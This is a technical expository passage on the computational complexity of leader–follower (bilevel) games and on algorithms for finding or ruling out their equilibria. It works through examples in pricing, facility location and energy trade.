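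In networks without loops, Scheder and Tantow's algorithm finds the best prices even if the leader has sites in both groups. If the fixed prices are whole numbers below W, it takes about W³n steps, where n is the number of sites. This is practical for small W, but W can be very large if prices have many digits, and the problem is then NP-complete. If the sites form a single line, the problem is easy whatever the prices are.

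Graph pricing is also easier in some cases. Lee mentions an algorithm that guarantees about 86% of the maximum when all buyers have the same budget, and another that can get as close to the maximum as one likes when the network of products is similar to a tree.

NP-hardness describes how a method's running time must grow on the most difficult markets of each size, so we can infer little from it about any particular market. With 20 buyers, a computer can easily check all of the roughly one million possible sets of buyers. Larger markets may also be easy if they lack the conflicts that the proofs build in, such as budgets that differ by enormous factors. Approximation guarantees also describe the worst case, so an algorithm may do much better on ordinary markets, as the coin-tossing algorithm did with three buyers.

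## How hard is it to find or rule out an equilibrium among several leaders?

With several leaders, there are four computing tasks to keep apart:

- **Follower equilibrium:** work out how the followers respond to a given profile of leaders' choices.
- **Best response:** find one leader's best choice when the other leaders' choices are fixed.
- **Existence:** decide whether the leaders have an equilibrium.
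- **Search:** find an equilibrium when a theorem guarantees that there is one.

Computing best responses, determining whether an equilibrium exists and finding one are different tasks, and solving one easily may not help with another. In Pang and Fukushima's game, a few lines of algebra give the follower's response and each leader's best response, but no pure equilibrium exists. A finite game always has a mixed equilibrium, but finding one may take a very long time.

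### Finding one follower equilibrium

If the followers have a concave potential function, as the two buyers did in the pricing example, a computer can find their equilibrium quickly by maximising that function. Without a potential function, finding an equilibrium can be much harder, even if concave payoffs guarantee that one exists.

NP-hardness is a poor measure here because an equilibrium always exists. Computer scientists use the class PPAD instead. Its defining problem concerns a network of points joined by arrows, where each point has at most one arrow coming in and one going out. The network therefore consists of separate lines and loops. Given one end of a line, the task is to find another end. There must be one, because the network is finite and the line has to stop somewhere. But the network can have 2ⁿ points, described only by short programs that compute each point's next and previous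 points. Following the line may take about 2ⁿ steps, and nobody knows a method that is always fast.

A problem is in PPAD if it can be translated efficiently into the End-of-the-Line problem, and PPAD-complete if End-of-the-Line can also be translated efficiently into it. Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng showed in 2006 that finding a mixed equilibrium of a finite two-player game is PPAD-complete. Papadimitriou, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Zampetakis (2022), in *The Computational Complexity of Multi-player Concave Games and Kakutani Fixed Points*, prove that finding an approximate equilibrium of a game with concave payoffs is also PPAD-complete. The task remains hard even if the payoffs are strongly concave polynomials of bounded degree and each player chooses numbers between fixed limits. Finding an exact equilibrium appears to be harder, partly because the equilibrium may involve irrational numbers.

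### Choosing among several follower equilibria

An optimistic leader needs the follower equilibrium that is best for that leader. Finding it can be hard even if finding some equilibrium is easy.

Suppose several firms each use one of two radio channels, and each wants as few neighbours as possible on its own channel. If firms that would gain by switching channels do so one at a time, every switch increases the number of neighbouring pairs on different channels. The process therefore reaches an equilibrium after at most as many switches as there are neighbouring pairs.

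Now suppose a leader earns 1 for each neighbouring pair on different channels. The arrangement that separates the most pairs is an equilibrium, because a firm that gained by switching would separate even more. An optimistic leader therefore has to find this arrangement, which means solving the NP-hard maximum cut problem. With four firms in a ring, alternating the channels separates all four pairs and earns the leader 4. Putting two adjacent firms on one channel and the remaining two on the other is also an equilibrium, but it earns the leader only 2.

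In this example, every equilibrium gives the leader at least half the maximum payoff, but this does not hold in general. *Methods for finding leader–follower equilibria with multiple followers* (Basilico, Coniglio and Gatti, 2017) studies a leader who commits to a strategy before several followers play a Nash equilibrium. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee this leader even an inverse-polynomial fraction of the optimal payoff.

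*Be a Leader or Become a Follower* (Castiglioni, Marchesi and Gatti, 2019) notes that limiting the number of followers doesn't usually make the problem easier. A coordinating device like the one described earlier does make it easy when the game is given as a full table of payoffs. The followers' incentive conditions are then linear inequalities in the outcome probabilities, so a linear program can find the best distribution over outcomes.

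Pessimistic leaders have a selection problem too. *Computing a Pessimistic Leader-Follower Equilibrium with Multiple Followers* (2018) describes games in which two followers see the leader's probabilities but not the action drawn. Each of the leader's actions has a corresponding outcome that is an equilibrium for the followers only if the leader plays that action often enough. The leader can therefore make any non-empty set of these outcomes the followers' pure equilibria. With 20 actions, there are more than a million such sets, and a pessimistic leader has to judge each set by the outcome that is worst for the leader.

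### Finding one leader's best response

The previous section showed that a single leader's problem can be NP-hard even when everything is linear. *Complexity of Bilevel Linear and Bilevel Pricing Problems* (2025) shows that the problem remains NP-hard when the leader chooses just one number. The proof also covers pessimistic leaders. The difficulty comes from the follower's constraints, and the problem becomes easy if the number of these constraints is fixed.

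If the follower must choose whole numbers, the leader's problem is harder. Sugishita and Carvalho (2026) prove in *On the Computational Complexity of Bilevel Integer Linear Programming* that its yes-or-no version is Σ₂ᵖ-complete.

Best responses also matter for checking a proposed equilibrium, because a search that finds no profitable deviation may have missed one. *Locally Optimal Solutions for Integer Programming Games* (2025) makes this point about games in which each player solves an integer program. Checking a proposed equilibrium in such a game means solving every player's program.

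### Deciding whether a pure equilibrium exists

Carvalho and colleagues prove the main hardness results for games with several leaders. They consider two leaders, each with one separate follower who solves a linear program. The leaders' constraints are linear, and so is each leader's payoff in its own variables. For these games,

- deciding whether a pure equilibrium exists is Σ₂ᵖ-hard
- a mixed equilibrium always exists if all the feasible sets are bounded
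- if even one leader's feasible set is unbounded, deciding whether a mixed equilibrium exists is also Σ₂ᵖ-hard.

The proof starts from the Subset Sum Interval problem: given a list of whole numbers and an interval, decide whether the interval contains a number that no subset of the list adds up to. Eggermont and Woeginger proved in 2013 that this problem is Σ₂ᵖ-hard. It has the form typical of Σ₂ᵖ, a "there exists" (a number in the interval) followed by a "for all" (subsets of the list).

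For the interval {3, 4} and the numbers 1, 2 and 4, the answer is no, because 3 = 1 + 2 and 4 is on the list. If the numbers are 1, 2 and 5, the answer is yes, because no subset adds up to 4.

To turn the puzzle into a game, let T be 4 plus the sum of the list. Leader 2 can take a safe payoff of T − 1 or fill a bag worth at most T. The bag must contain one of two base items, worth T − 3 and T − 4, and may also contain numbers from the list. Leader 1 encodes s by blocking one base item, so that the item worth T − s is left. The bag is then worth

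T − s + (the sum of the numbers added),

and it can beat the safe payoff only by reaching exactly T. That requires a subset that adds up to s.

| List | s | Base item left | Best bag | Safe payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 4 | 3 | 8 | 8 + 1 + 2 = 11 | 10 |
| 1, 2, 4 | 4 | 7 | 7 + 4 = 11 | 10 |
| 1, 2, 5 | 3 | 9 | 9 + 1 + 2 = 12 | 11 |
| 1, 2, 5 | 4 | 8 | 8 + 1 + 2 = 11 | 11 |

Leader 1 also chooses between playing safe and raiding the bag. Playing safe earns T − 1 if leader 2 also plays safe, and nothing otherwise. A raid takes the bag's contents and leaves leader 2 with nothing, but earns nothing if there is no bag.

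No pure equilibrium includes a filled bag, because leader 1 would raid it and leader 2 would then prefer the safe payoff. The only possible pure equilibrium has both leaders playing safe, and it is stable only if leader 1 has encoded a number that no subset sums to. With the numbers 1, 2 and 5, leader 1 can encode 4, so an equilibrium exists. With 1, 2 and 4, there is none, because leader 2 wants to fill the bag whatever leader 1 encodes.

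For an interval of 2ʳ consecutive numbers, the game has 2r base items, and leader 1 blocks r of them to write s in binary. The game therefore stays small even if the interval is too long to search.

The followers only make sure that the leaders' variables are 0 or 1, so that nobody can take a fraction of an item. For a variable x between 0 and 1, the follower picks the smallest y that is at least −x and at least x − 1. The leader must choose an x for which y is not negative, which leaves only 0 and 1. At x = 0.3, for example, y is −0.3, so that choice is not allowed.

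The published proof needs a small repair. It allows leader 1 to block fewer than r base items. When that happens, a penalty in leader 2's payoff makes filling the bag unprofitable, so the game has a pure equilibrium whatever the numbers are. Requiring leader 1 to block exactly r items, as in the example, fixes this.

The theorem also implies that, unless NP and Σ₂ᵖ are the same class, some of these games have an equilibrium but no quickly checkable proof that one exists, and others have no equilibrium but no quickly checkable proof of that either. The theorem does not determine how long a computer would need to decide. Trying every subset for every s solves Subset Sum Interval for a list of k numbers in at most 4ᵏ checks, because the puzzle limits the interval to 2ᵏ numbers.

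### From separate followers to shared followers

The same hardness applies to games with shared followers, since separate followers are a special case of them.

Carvalho and colleagues assume optimistic leaders, but the result doesn't depend on this, because each follower in the proof has a unique best response.

However, the leaders in the proof have unusual payoffs and constraints, so the theorem does not show that deciding existence is hard in special cases such as sellers posting prices to ordinary buyers.

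Whole-number constraints on the leaders' decisions would make the problem hard even without followers. *Random-Restart Best-Response Dynamics for Large-Scale Integer Programming Games and Their Applications* (2024) cites a 2018 result that deciding whether a game in which each player solves an integer program has a pure equilibrium is Σ₂ᵖ-complete.

### When the leaders may randomise

If all the feasible sets are bounded, the game between the leaders has a mixed equilibrium. Each leader's feasible set is made up of finitely many pieces with flat sides, and a linear payoff is always highest at a corner of one of them. The leaders therefore need to consider only finitely many corners, so Nash's theorem applies.

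The game with 1, 2 and 4 has the following equilibrium. Leader 1 always blocks the base item worth 7, plays safe with probability 10/11 and raids with probability 1/11. Leader 2 takes the safe payoff half the time and otherwise fills a bag with 8, 1 and 2. The bag is worth 11 but survives with probability 10/11, so leader 2 expects 10 from either option. A successful raid gives leader 1 a payoff of 10, because either base item counts as 7 for the raider. Because leader 2 fills the bag only half the time, leader 1 expects 5 from either raiding or playing safe.

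If a feasible set is unbounded, even a mixed equilibrium may not exist. Carvalho and colleagues show that deciding whether an equilibrium exists is hard by building a different game from the same puzzle. Leader 1 chooses a number s in the interval and a second number z, which has no upper limit. Leader 2 has a strong incentive to copy s, and then fills a space of size s with numbers from the list. If there is room left, leader 2 adds a filler worth ½. Leader 1 earns z if leader 2 doesn't use the filler, and nothing if it does.

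If the numbers are 1, 2 and 4, leader 2 can always fill the space exactly. Leader 1 then wants z to be as large as possible, but z has no maximum, so no equilibrium exists. If the numbers are 1, 2 and 5, leader 1 can name 4. Leader 2 then fills 3 of the 4 units and adds the filler, so leader 1 earns nothing whatever z is and has no reason to change it.

### Shops that share customers

Shared followers can make it hard to decide whether an equilibrium exists, even when the followers' response is unique and easy to compute. *Strategic Facility Location with Clients That Minimize Total Waiting Time* (Krogmann, Lenzner and Skopalik, 2022) studies shops that choose locations and customers who then divide their spending among the shops they can reach. The more customers spend at a shop, the longer the wait there. Each customer minimises their own total waiting time, and each shop maximises its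 sales.

In their smallest example without a pure equilibrium, two shops choose among four corners of a one-way street. The customers at corners 1 to 4 spend 3, 2, 7 and 1, and each can use a shop at their own corner or the next one. The best locations are:

| Rival's corner | Best corner | Sales there |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 9 |
| 2 | 4 | 8 |
| 3 | 2 | 5 |
| 4 | 3 | 5.25 |

No two corners are best replies to each other. If one shop is at corner 2, the other's best reply is corner 4. The best reply to corner 4 is corner 3, and the best reply to corner 3 is corner 2.

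Krogmann and co-authors prove that deciding whether such a game has an equilibrium is NP-hard. They combine k copies of this street with a second district and 2k shops. In the district, a shop sells 5.25 if it shares no customers with another shop. If k shops can locate there without sharing customers, the other k can take one street each, and no shop gains by moving. If they can't, some shop there sells at most 4.375 and would do better on a street with only one other shop. But when two shops are on the same street, one of them can always gain by moving, so the game has no equilibrium. Deciding whether k shops can locate in the district without sharing customers is the independent set problem, which is NP-hard.

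This question is probably easier than the one about the two leaders with bags. It is in NP because each shop has a short list of locations, so anyone can check a proposed equilibrium by computing the customers' response to each possible move.

*Two-Stage Facility Location Games with Strategic Clients and Facilities* (2021) shows that an equilibrium always exists if customers minimise their longest wait instead of their total wait, and gives a fast way to check whether a placement is an equilibrium. On the street above, one equilibrium has shops at corners 2 and 4, with sales of 5 and 8. The shop at corner 2 has no reason to move to corner 3 because it would still sell 5. When customers minimised their total wait, the same move raised its sales to 5.25.

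Customers who can't divide their spending may have several equilibria. *Equilibria in Two-Stage Facility Location with Atomic Clients* (Krogmann, Lenzner and colleagues, 2024) shows that the shops always have an equilibrium if all customers spend the same amount. If customers spend different amounts, deciding whether even an approximate equilibrium exists is NP-complete. This holds for any tolerance below the golden ratio, about 1.618. A tolerance of 1.5 means that moving can't increase any shop's sales by more than half.

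### Finding an equilibrium that must exist

If the leaders have a finite set of choices and a potential function, they can reach a pure equilibrium by making one profitable change at a time. Each change increases the potential, so the process must stop, but it may take exponentially many steps. In the radio example, each switch separated at least one more pair, but if some pairs interfere more strongly than others, a switch may increase the potential by only a tiny amount.

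Problems in the class PLS can be solved by repeated small improvements, where each step is quick but the number of steps may be huge. The 2022 facility paper shows that finding an exact equilibrium is PLS-complete if customers divide their spending equally among the shops they can reach. An approximate equilibrium is easier to find, because if k shops move only when they can increase their sales by at least a fraction ε, the number of moves grows no faster than (k² log k)/ε. If the shops keep the placement where these moves end but customers instead minimise their total waiting time, no shop can increase its sales to more than 3 + 2ε times their current level by moving.

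If the leaders' reduced payoffs are concave, a fixed-point theorem guarantees an equilibrium, but finding even an approximate one can be PPAD-hard. This is true even when each follower has only one option, because we can treat the players of a hard concave game as leaders and add such followers to it.

Kapron and Samieefar use the same idea in a PPAD-completeness theorem for games with two leaders. Their theorem concerns the simplified games that Pang and Fukushima proposed, in which each leader replaces the followers' true responses with a convex set. This set may include responses that the followers would never choose, or leave out some that they would. The theorem assumes that

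- the leaders' costs are convex, and their choice sets are convex and bounded
- each follower minimises a convex quadratic cost subject to linear constraints
- the sets that replace the true responses are bounded and never empty
- an approximate solution is enough.

Pang and Fukushima's own example showed that a solution of the simplified game may not be an equilibrium of the original. The theorem therefore shows how hard it is to solve the simplified problem, but doesn't make it easier to decide whether the original has a solution.

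*When do Mixed-Integer Games Admit Rational Equilibria?* (Duguet, Harks and colleagues, 2026) identifies a further obstacle to exact methods in games where players choose both whole numbers and continuous quantities and all the data are rational. If each player's payoff is linear in its own choices and no player's constraints depend on its rivals' choices, a game with an equilibrium always has a rational one. If either condition fails, every equilibrium may be irrational, so a computer can't write one out as fractions.

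In one of their examples, two players face the same decision in equilibrium, but one must join and the other must stay out. Both must therefore be indifferent, which requires a third player's number y to satisfy

−¼y² + y + 1 = 0.

The only solution within that player's limits is 2 − 2√2, or about −0.83. Complementarity conditions likewise give leaders' problems a mix of continuous and either-or choices. If the leaders share followers, these conditions can also depend on rivals' choices, so the guarantee of an equilibrium in rational numbers no longer applies.

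### Games that stay easy

Linear demand often makes the problem easy. Suppose the price is 100 minus total output, two followers have a unit cost of 10, and two leaders have unit costs of 10 and 13. While all four firms produce, leader i's best output satisfies

xᵢ = 120 − X − 3cᵢ,

where X is the leaders' total output and cᵢ is leader i's unit cost. Adding the two equations gives X = 57, so the leaders produce 33 and 24. Each follower then produces 11, and the price is 21. With n leaders, there are n linear equations, which a computer can solve in about n³ steps.

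The equations apply only if every firm produces. In general, one might have to check every combination of active firms, and the n leaders alone have 2ⁿ combinations. But in this market, the leaders with the highest costs stop producing first, so there are only n groups of active leaders to check as long as the followers remain active.

An equilibrium is also easy to find when the leaders' reduced payoffs have a concave potential that is quick to compute. Maximising that potential gives an equilibrium, as it did for the two sellers in the pricing example.

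One can check every profile if there are few leaders with few options and the followers' response is unique and quick to compute. Two sellers with 100 possible prices each have only 10,000 profiles, but ten such sellers have 10²⁰.

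## How are these games solved in practice, and what do the answers prove?

Most methods turn the two-stage game into a one-stage problem that a computer can search. Depending on the method, the answer may be an equilibrium, a profile where no leader can gain from a small change in their own strategy, or only a point where certain derivatives are zero. A few methods can prove that no equilibrium exists.

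### One system for prices and purchases

The usual first step is to replace each follower's problem with its optimality conditions. *KKT Reformulations for Single Leader and Multi-Follower Games* (2025) regards such a step as necessary for numerical work. In the example with two sellers and two buyers, each buyer takes x from seller 1 and y from seller 2. While both sellers have customers, the buyers' conditions are

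2x + y = 10 − p₁ and x + 2y = 10 − p₂.

Seller 1 then chooses p₁, x and y together to maximise its profit 2p₁x, subject to these two equations. With Lagrange multipliers α and β on the equations, the first-order conditions are

α = 2x, 2α + β = 2p₁ and α + 2β = 0.

Seller 2 has three similar conditions with its own multipliers. Together, both sellers' conditions and the buyers' two equations make eight equations in eight unknowns. Eliminating the multipliers leaves p₁ = 1.5x and p₂ = 1.5y, so both prices are 10/3 and every purchase is 20/9, as before. This calculation doesn't use a formula for the buyers' response, so it also works when no such formula exists.

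Hu and Fukushima describe the general version, which treats each leader's MPEC as an ordinary nonlinear program, collects all the leaders' first-order conditions, and passes them to the PATH solver. One drawback, which Hori and colleagues point out, is that solving the system often requires second or higher derivatives of the followers' payoffs, because the first derivatives already appear in the constraints.

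### Why the system has so many branches

The equations above assume that every buyer buys from every seller. In general, each equation becomes a complementarity condition, under which either the purchase is zero or the buyer's marginal benefit equals the price.

Suppose a single seller with no costs faces one buyer with demand 10 − p and another with demand 16 − 4p, each cut off at zero. Two conditions give four branches:

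| Who buys | Possible prices | Best price | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | Up to 4 | 2.6 | 33.8 |
| Only the first buyer | 4 to 10 | 5 | 25 |
| Only the second buyer | None | – | – |
| Neither | 10 or more | Any | 0 |

Each branch is an easy problem, and comparing them shows that the best price is 2.6. But m conditions can create up to 2ᵐ branches, which is about 10¹⁵ for 50 conditions. The game with two sellers and two buyers has four purchases and therefore 16 branches, but the buyers behave alike, so only the four cases in the earlier table arise.

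To avoid listing the cases in which a or b is zero, one can write each condition as a ≥ 0, b ≥ 0 and ab ≤ 0, and use a standard nonlinear solver. Such solvers usually rely on regularity conditions, which in effect require that a small move can make every binding inequality hold strictly. No move can do that here, because if a and b are both positive, so is ab. If a = 0 and b is positive, for example, a ≥ 0 bounds a from below and ab ≤ 0 bounds it from above, so the multipliers on these two constraints can both grow without limit while cancelling out. This can cause difficulties for a solver even at a correct solution.

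*Solving Multi-Follower Games* (Lampariello, Sagratella and colleagues, 2023) shows that the approaches that usually restore regularity with one follower do not guarantee it with several.

### Stationary points and local equilibria

A stationary point satisfies the first-order conditions. In the example above, p = 5 is both stationary and a local maximum. A solver that starts at p = 6 and increases profit at each step will stop at 5, with a profit of 25. It won't find the better price of 2.6, because profit first falls to 24 as the price drops from 5 to 4.

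If several such sellers each had their own two buyers, all of them charging 5 would be a local equilibrium, since no seller could gain by a small price change. It would not be a Nash equilibrium, because a seller could gain by a larger change. Hu and Fukushima note that stationary points and Nash equilibria coincide if each leader's cost is convex in its own choice, but the followers' response often makes that cost nonconvex.

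Lampariello and colleagues warn that replacing the followers' problems with their optimality conditions can also create false local solutions. Suppose a leader chooses x between −1 and 1 and wants it to be as large as possible. A follower then chooses the largest y that exceeds neither 1 + x nor 1 − x. The leader's best choice is x = 1. At x = 0, both of the follower's limits bind, and the follower's optimality conditions hold with a multiplier of 1 on the first limit and 0 on the second. After a small change, the first multiplier would still be positive, so y would have to equal 1 + x. This is impossible for any positive x because y can't exceed 1 − x. A local search over x, y and the multipliers can therefore stop at x = 0, although the leader could gain by raising x slightly.

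### Letting the leaders take turns

Best-response iteration solves each leader's problem while holding the other leaders' choices fixed. In the Gauss–Seidel version, the leaders update one after another, each using the others' latest choices, while in the Gauss–Jacobi version they all update at once.

In the two-seller example, each seller's best price is (10 + the rival's price)/4, as long as the rival charges no more than 50/7. If both start at zero and update together, both charge 2.5, then 3.125, 3.281 and 3.320, approaching 10/3. The distance to 10/3 shrinks by a factor of four each round, because each seller adjusts its price by a quarter of any change in its rival's price. Every other starting point leads to the same prices, because neither seller charges more than 5 after the first round, so the formula applies from then on.

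If the leaders in Pang and Fukushima's game take turns starting from (0, 0), they cycle endlessly through the four profiles shown earlier.

Cycling does not prove that there is no equilibrium. In the quantity game with a − c = 90 and three leaders, each leader's best output is half the difference between 90 and its rivals' total output. If all three start at zero and update together, they alternate between producing 45 each and producing nothing. Yet each producing 22.5 is an equilibrium, and the leaders approach it if they take turns. They produce 45, 22.5 and 11.25 in the first round, and about 28.1, 25.3 and 18.3 in the second.

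An iteration that stops has reached an equilibrium only if each leader's problem was solved globally. In the example with two profit peaks, a seller who searched only near its current price could stay at a price of 5.

The procedure stops when no leader can gain more than a set tolerance by deviating. After two rounds in the two-seller example, both sellers charge 3.125 and earn about 14.32, and neither could gain more than 0.033 by deviating. In Pang and Fukushima's game, one of the leaders can always gain at least ⅛, so the procedure would never stop with a tolerance below ⅛.

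### When taking turns provably works

*A Gauss-Seidel method for solving multi-leader-multi-follower games* proves convergence for leaders with separate followers. It replaces each complementarity condition with a yes-or-no variable s and the constraints

0 ≤ a ≤ Ms and 0 ≤ b ≤ M(1 − s),

where M is a large number. A mixed-integer solver can then search the branches for a global best response, though too small an M would exclude some genuine follower responses. Each leader minimises its cost plus a penalty for moving away from its previous choice, and the penalty's weight never increases.

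The theorem's main assumptions are that

- the followers have an equilibrium whatever their leader chooses, and their costs are differentiable and convex in their own choices
- each leader's cost is continuous and has two parts, one that depends on all the leaders' choices and one that depends only on its own choice and its followers' responses
- the first parts have a common potential function
- the profiles at which the overall potential is no higher than at the start form a closed, bounded set.

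No update raises the potential, so the sequence has at least one accumulation point (a point it keeps coming arbitrarily close to). Every such point is an equilibrium among optimistic leaders. The theorem gives no limit on the number of rounds.

If a leader's followers share a constraint, the method considers only equilibria in which that constraint has the same multiplier for all of them.

The paper tests the method on 50 random games in which five ride-hailing platforms set prices and wages in three areas. Each platform has ten drivers, who must together offer a minimum number of rides. The method reached an equilibrium, in some cases in fewer than ten rounds, and computing each best response took about 0.01 seconds. As printed, however, the profit formula depends on how many drivers a platform's rivals attract, which the theorem's assumptions exclude. A final check, in which the platforms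 re-optimised in turn, confirmed the result and is better evidence than the theorem.

The same test included a simpler method, which finds an equilibrium among the leaders with the followers' choices fixed, then one among the followers with the leaders' choices fixed, and repeats. Its results swung more and more widely. Even if it had converged, it would have solved a different game, because leaders who treat the followers' choices as fixed in effect move at the same time as the followers. In the quantity game with two leaders, two followers and quadratic costs, such a method could converge only to the point where all four firms produce 10/3, whereas in the Stackelberg equilibrium each leader produces 4 and each follower produces 3.

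### Smoothing the followers' response

Smoothing removes the kinks where a follower starts or stops buying. If the follower's response is y = max(0, z), then y and y − z are both non-negative and their product is zero. Smoothing sets the product to a small positive number ε² instead, which gives

y = ½(z + √(z² + 4ε²)).

This curve has no kink and is ε above the true response at z = 0. One then solves the smoothed game for successively smaller ε.

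*Solving Quadratic Multi-Leader-Follower Games by Smoothing the Follower's Best Response* proves that this smoothing method works when each leader's cost is the sum of a strictly convex quadratic function of its own choice and a term, the same for all leaders, that never falls as the followers' response rises. The response must be a maximum of linear functions, and the leaders' choice sets must be closed and convex. The smoothed game then has exactly one equilibrium for each ε. As ε shrinks to zero, every accumulation point of these equilibria is a global equilibrium of the original game. At least one accumulation point exists if the choice sets are also bounded.

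The original game may have other equilibria that smoothing does not find. Suppose Pang and Fukushima's follower, who chooses y = max(0, 1 − x₁ − x₂), faces two new leaders who each minimise ½xᵢ² + y. Every pair of choices between 0 and 1 with x₁ + x₂ = 1 is an equilibrium, because reducing xᵢ would raise y by more than any fall in ½xᵢ², and increasing xᵢ would raise ½xᵢ² without lowering y. The smoothed game has only the equilibrium (½, ½), whatever ε is.

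With Pang and Fukushima's original leaders, the conditions fail because leader 2 wants y to be large. The smoothed game then has a line of points that satisfy both leaders' first-order conditions, even though leader 2's cost is at its maximum there. A solver that checks only first-order conditions would accept these points for every ε, although the original game has no equilibrium.

*A method for multi-leader-multi-follower games by smoothing the followers' response function* smooths the followers' optimality conditions directly, so it doesn't need a formula for their response. Hori and colleagues explain that it does this with the Fischer–Burmeister function. For two non-negative quantities a and b, one of which must be zero, the smoothed condition can be written as

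a + b = √(a² + b² + 2ε²),

which again means ab = ε². The followers' equilibrium must still be unique. And if the leaders' reduced payoffs are not concave, solving the first-order conditions establishes only a stationary point.

### Methods that need fewer derivatives

*Finding a Multiple Follower Stackelberg Equilibrium* (2025) gives a method that uses only first derivatives to solve games with one leader and several followers. The method alternates between approximating the followers' equilibrium and improving the leader's choice. Under smoothness and monotonicity assumptions, it reaches a point that is stationary up to a tolerance ε. The bound on its running time grows at least as fast as 1/ε⁶, so halving the tolerance multiplies the bound by at least 64.

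Lampariello and colleagues also consider one leader. They require each follower's cost to be within a tolerance of the lowest that follower could achieve. Their method computes a follower equilibrium only once, at the start, and then solves a series of convex problems. It converges to a stationary point if it solves these problems exactly and each follower's cost is jointly convex in all players' choices.

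The 2026 method by Hori and colleagues handles several leaders and doesn't need derivatives of the followers' cost functions. It penalizes the leaders for any gain the followers could still make by deviating, and it subtracts a penalty for large deviations when measuring that gain.

If the followers' problems are not convex, however, the measured gain can be zero at a point that is not an equilibrium. In Hori and colleagues' example, a player at 0 could improve its objective value by 1 if it moved to 1, but the penalty for that move is also 1, so the measured gain is zero. They report no computational tests.

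### An exact method for leaders with separate followers

Carvalho and colleagues give an algorithm that either finds an exact mixed equilibrium or proves that there is none. It applies to optimistic leaders who have separate followers and whose payoffs are linear in their own choices. The followers have convex quadratic costs and linear constraints. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Write each leader's feasible set as a union of polyhedra (regions with flat sides), one for each branch of its followers' complementarity conditions.
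2. Fill in the gaps between these pieces to obtain the smallest convex set that contains them.
3. Find a pure equilibrium of the game in which leaders may choose any point of these larger sets.
4. If a leader's equilibrium choice lies in a gap, write it as a weighted average of points that are really available, and use the weights as probabilities.

Suppose the followers' conditions restrict each of two leaders to 0 or 1. Leader 1 earns (2x₁ − 1)(2x₂ − 1), so it wants to match leader 2, and leader 2 earns the negative of this. If the leaders could choose any number from 0 to 1, the equilibrium would be (½, ½). Since ½ is not available, each leader chooses 0 or 1 with equal probability.

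The method works because linear payoffs depend only on the average of each leader's choices. For the same reason, any mixed equilibrium of the original game gives a pure equilibrium of the filled-in game, so if the filled-in game has no pure equilibrium, the original has no mixed equilibrium.

The feasible set of a leader with m complementarity conditions can have 2ᵐ pieces, so a second version starts with only a few. It finds an equilibrium using those pieces, then checks whether any leader could gain by choosing a point elsewhere in its full feasible set. If so, it adds the piece containing that point and solves again.

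The check is necessary because a game restricted to some of the pieces can have an equilibrium when the full game has none. Carvalho and colleagues' example of this fails because they overlook an equilibrium in which one leader is indifferent, but a slightly changed version works. Let leader 1 choose x ≥ 0 to minimise xz, while leader 2 chooses z from −5 to −1 or from 1 to 5 to minimise (x + 1)z. Leader 2 always chooses −5, and leader 1 can then always do better by increasing x, so there is no equilibrium. If the algorithm has considered only the piece from 1 to 5, it finds an equilibrium at x = 0 and z = 1.

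The full game can have an equilibrium even when the restricted game has none, so the algorithm must include every piece to prove that the full game has no equilibrium.

A third version looks only for pure equilibria by requiring all the weight to be on one piece.

### How fast the exact method is

Carvalho and colleagues test the three versions on energy trade, with governments as leaders and energy producers as followers. Set A has games with three to five countries, and set B has games with seven. Each country has up to three producers. A game counts as solved if, within 30 minutes, the algorithm finds an equilibrium or proves that none exists. Unsolved games count as 30 minutes in the averages.

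| Version | Set A: solved | Set A: average time | Set B: solved | Set B: average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pieces at once | 140 of 149 | 120 seconds | 20 of 50 | 1,174 seconds |
| Pieces added gradually (fastest setting) | 149 of 149 | 3.7 seconds | 47 of 50 | 263 seconds |
| Pure equilibria only | 122 of 149 | 328 seconds | 10 of 50 | 1,442 seconds |

The order in which the algorithm adds pieces greatly affects how many games it solves. Across the nine settings tested, the gradual version solved between 29 and 47 of the games in set B.

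In set A, 82 games had no equilibrium even in mixed strategies, which is possible only if some leader's feasible set is unbounded. The version that uses all the pieces at once took 0.12 seconds on average to prove that no equilibrium existed, less than any setting of the gradual version.

A game may have several equilibria, and the algorithm returns just one. In 50 further games with two countries, Carvalho and colleagues find that allowing trade reduced total emissions by about 36% on average. That average covers only the equilibria the solver found, and others might give a different result. The version of the algorithm with all the pieces can search for the equilibrium that is best by a chosen criterion, such as lowest emissions.

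*The Cut-and-Play Algorithm* (2021) starts with convex sets that are too large and cuts away parts that the leaders can't choose. If the leaders' choices in an equilibrium over the larger sets also lie in the filled-in sets, they form an equilibrium of the filled-in game, because the larger sets include every deviation that the filled-in sets allow. The algorithm therefore has to check whether the choices are feasible, whereas the gradual version has to check for profitable deviations.

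It also allows payoffs that multiply a leader's choice by the choices of several rivals, and handles leaders who must choose whole numbers. Like the earlier algorithm, it returns an exact mixed equilibrium or a proof that none exists. In tests on the same class of games, it was faster than the earlier algorithm and found better solutions.
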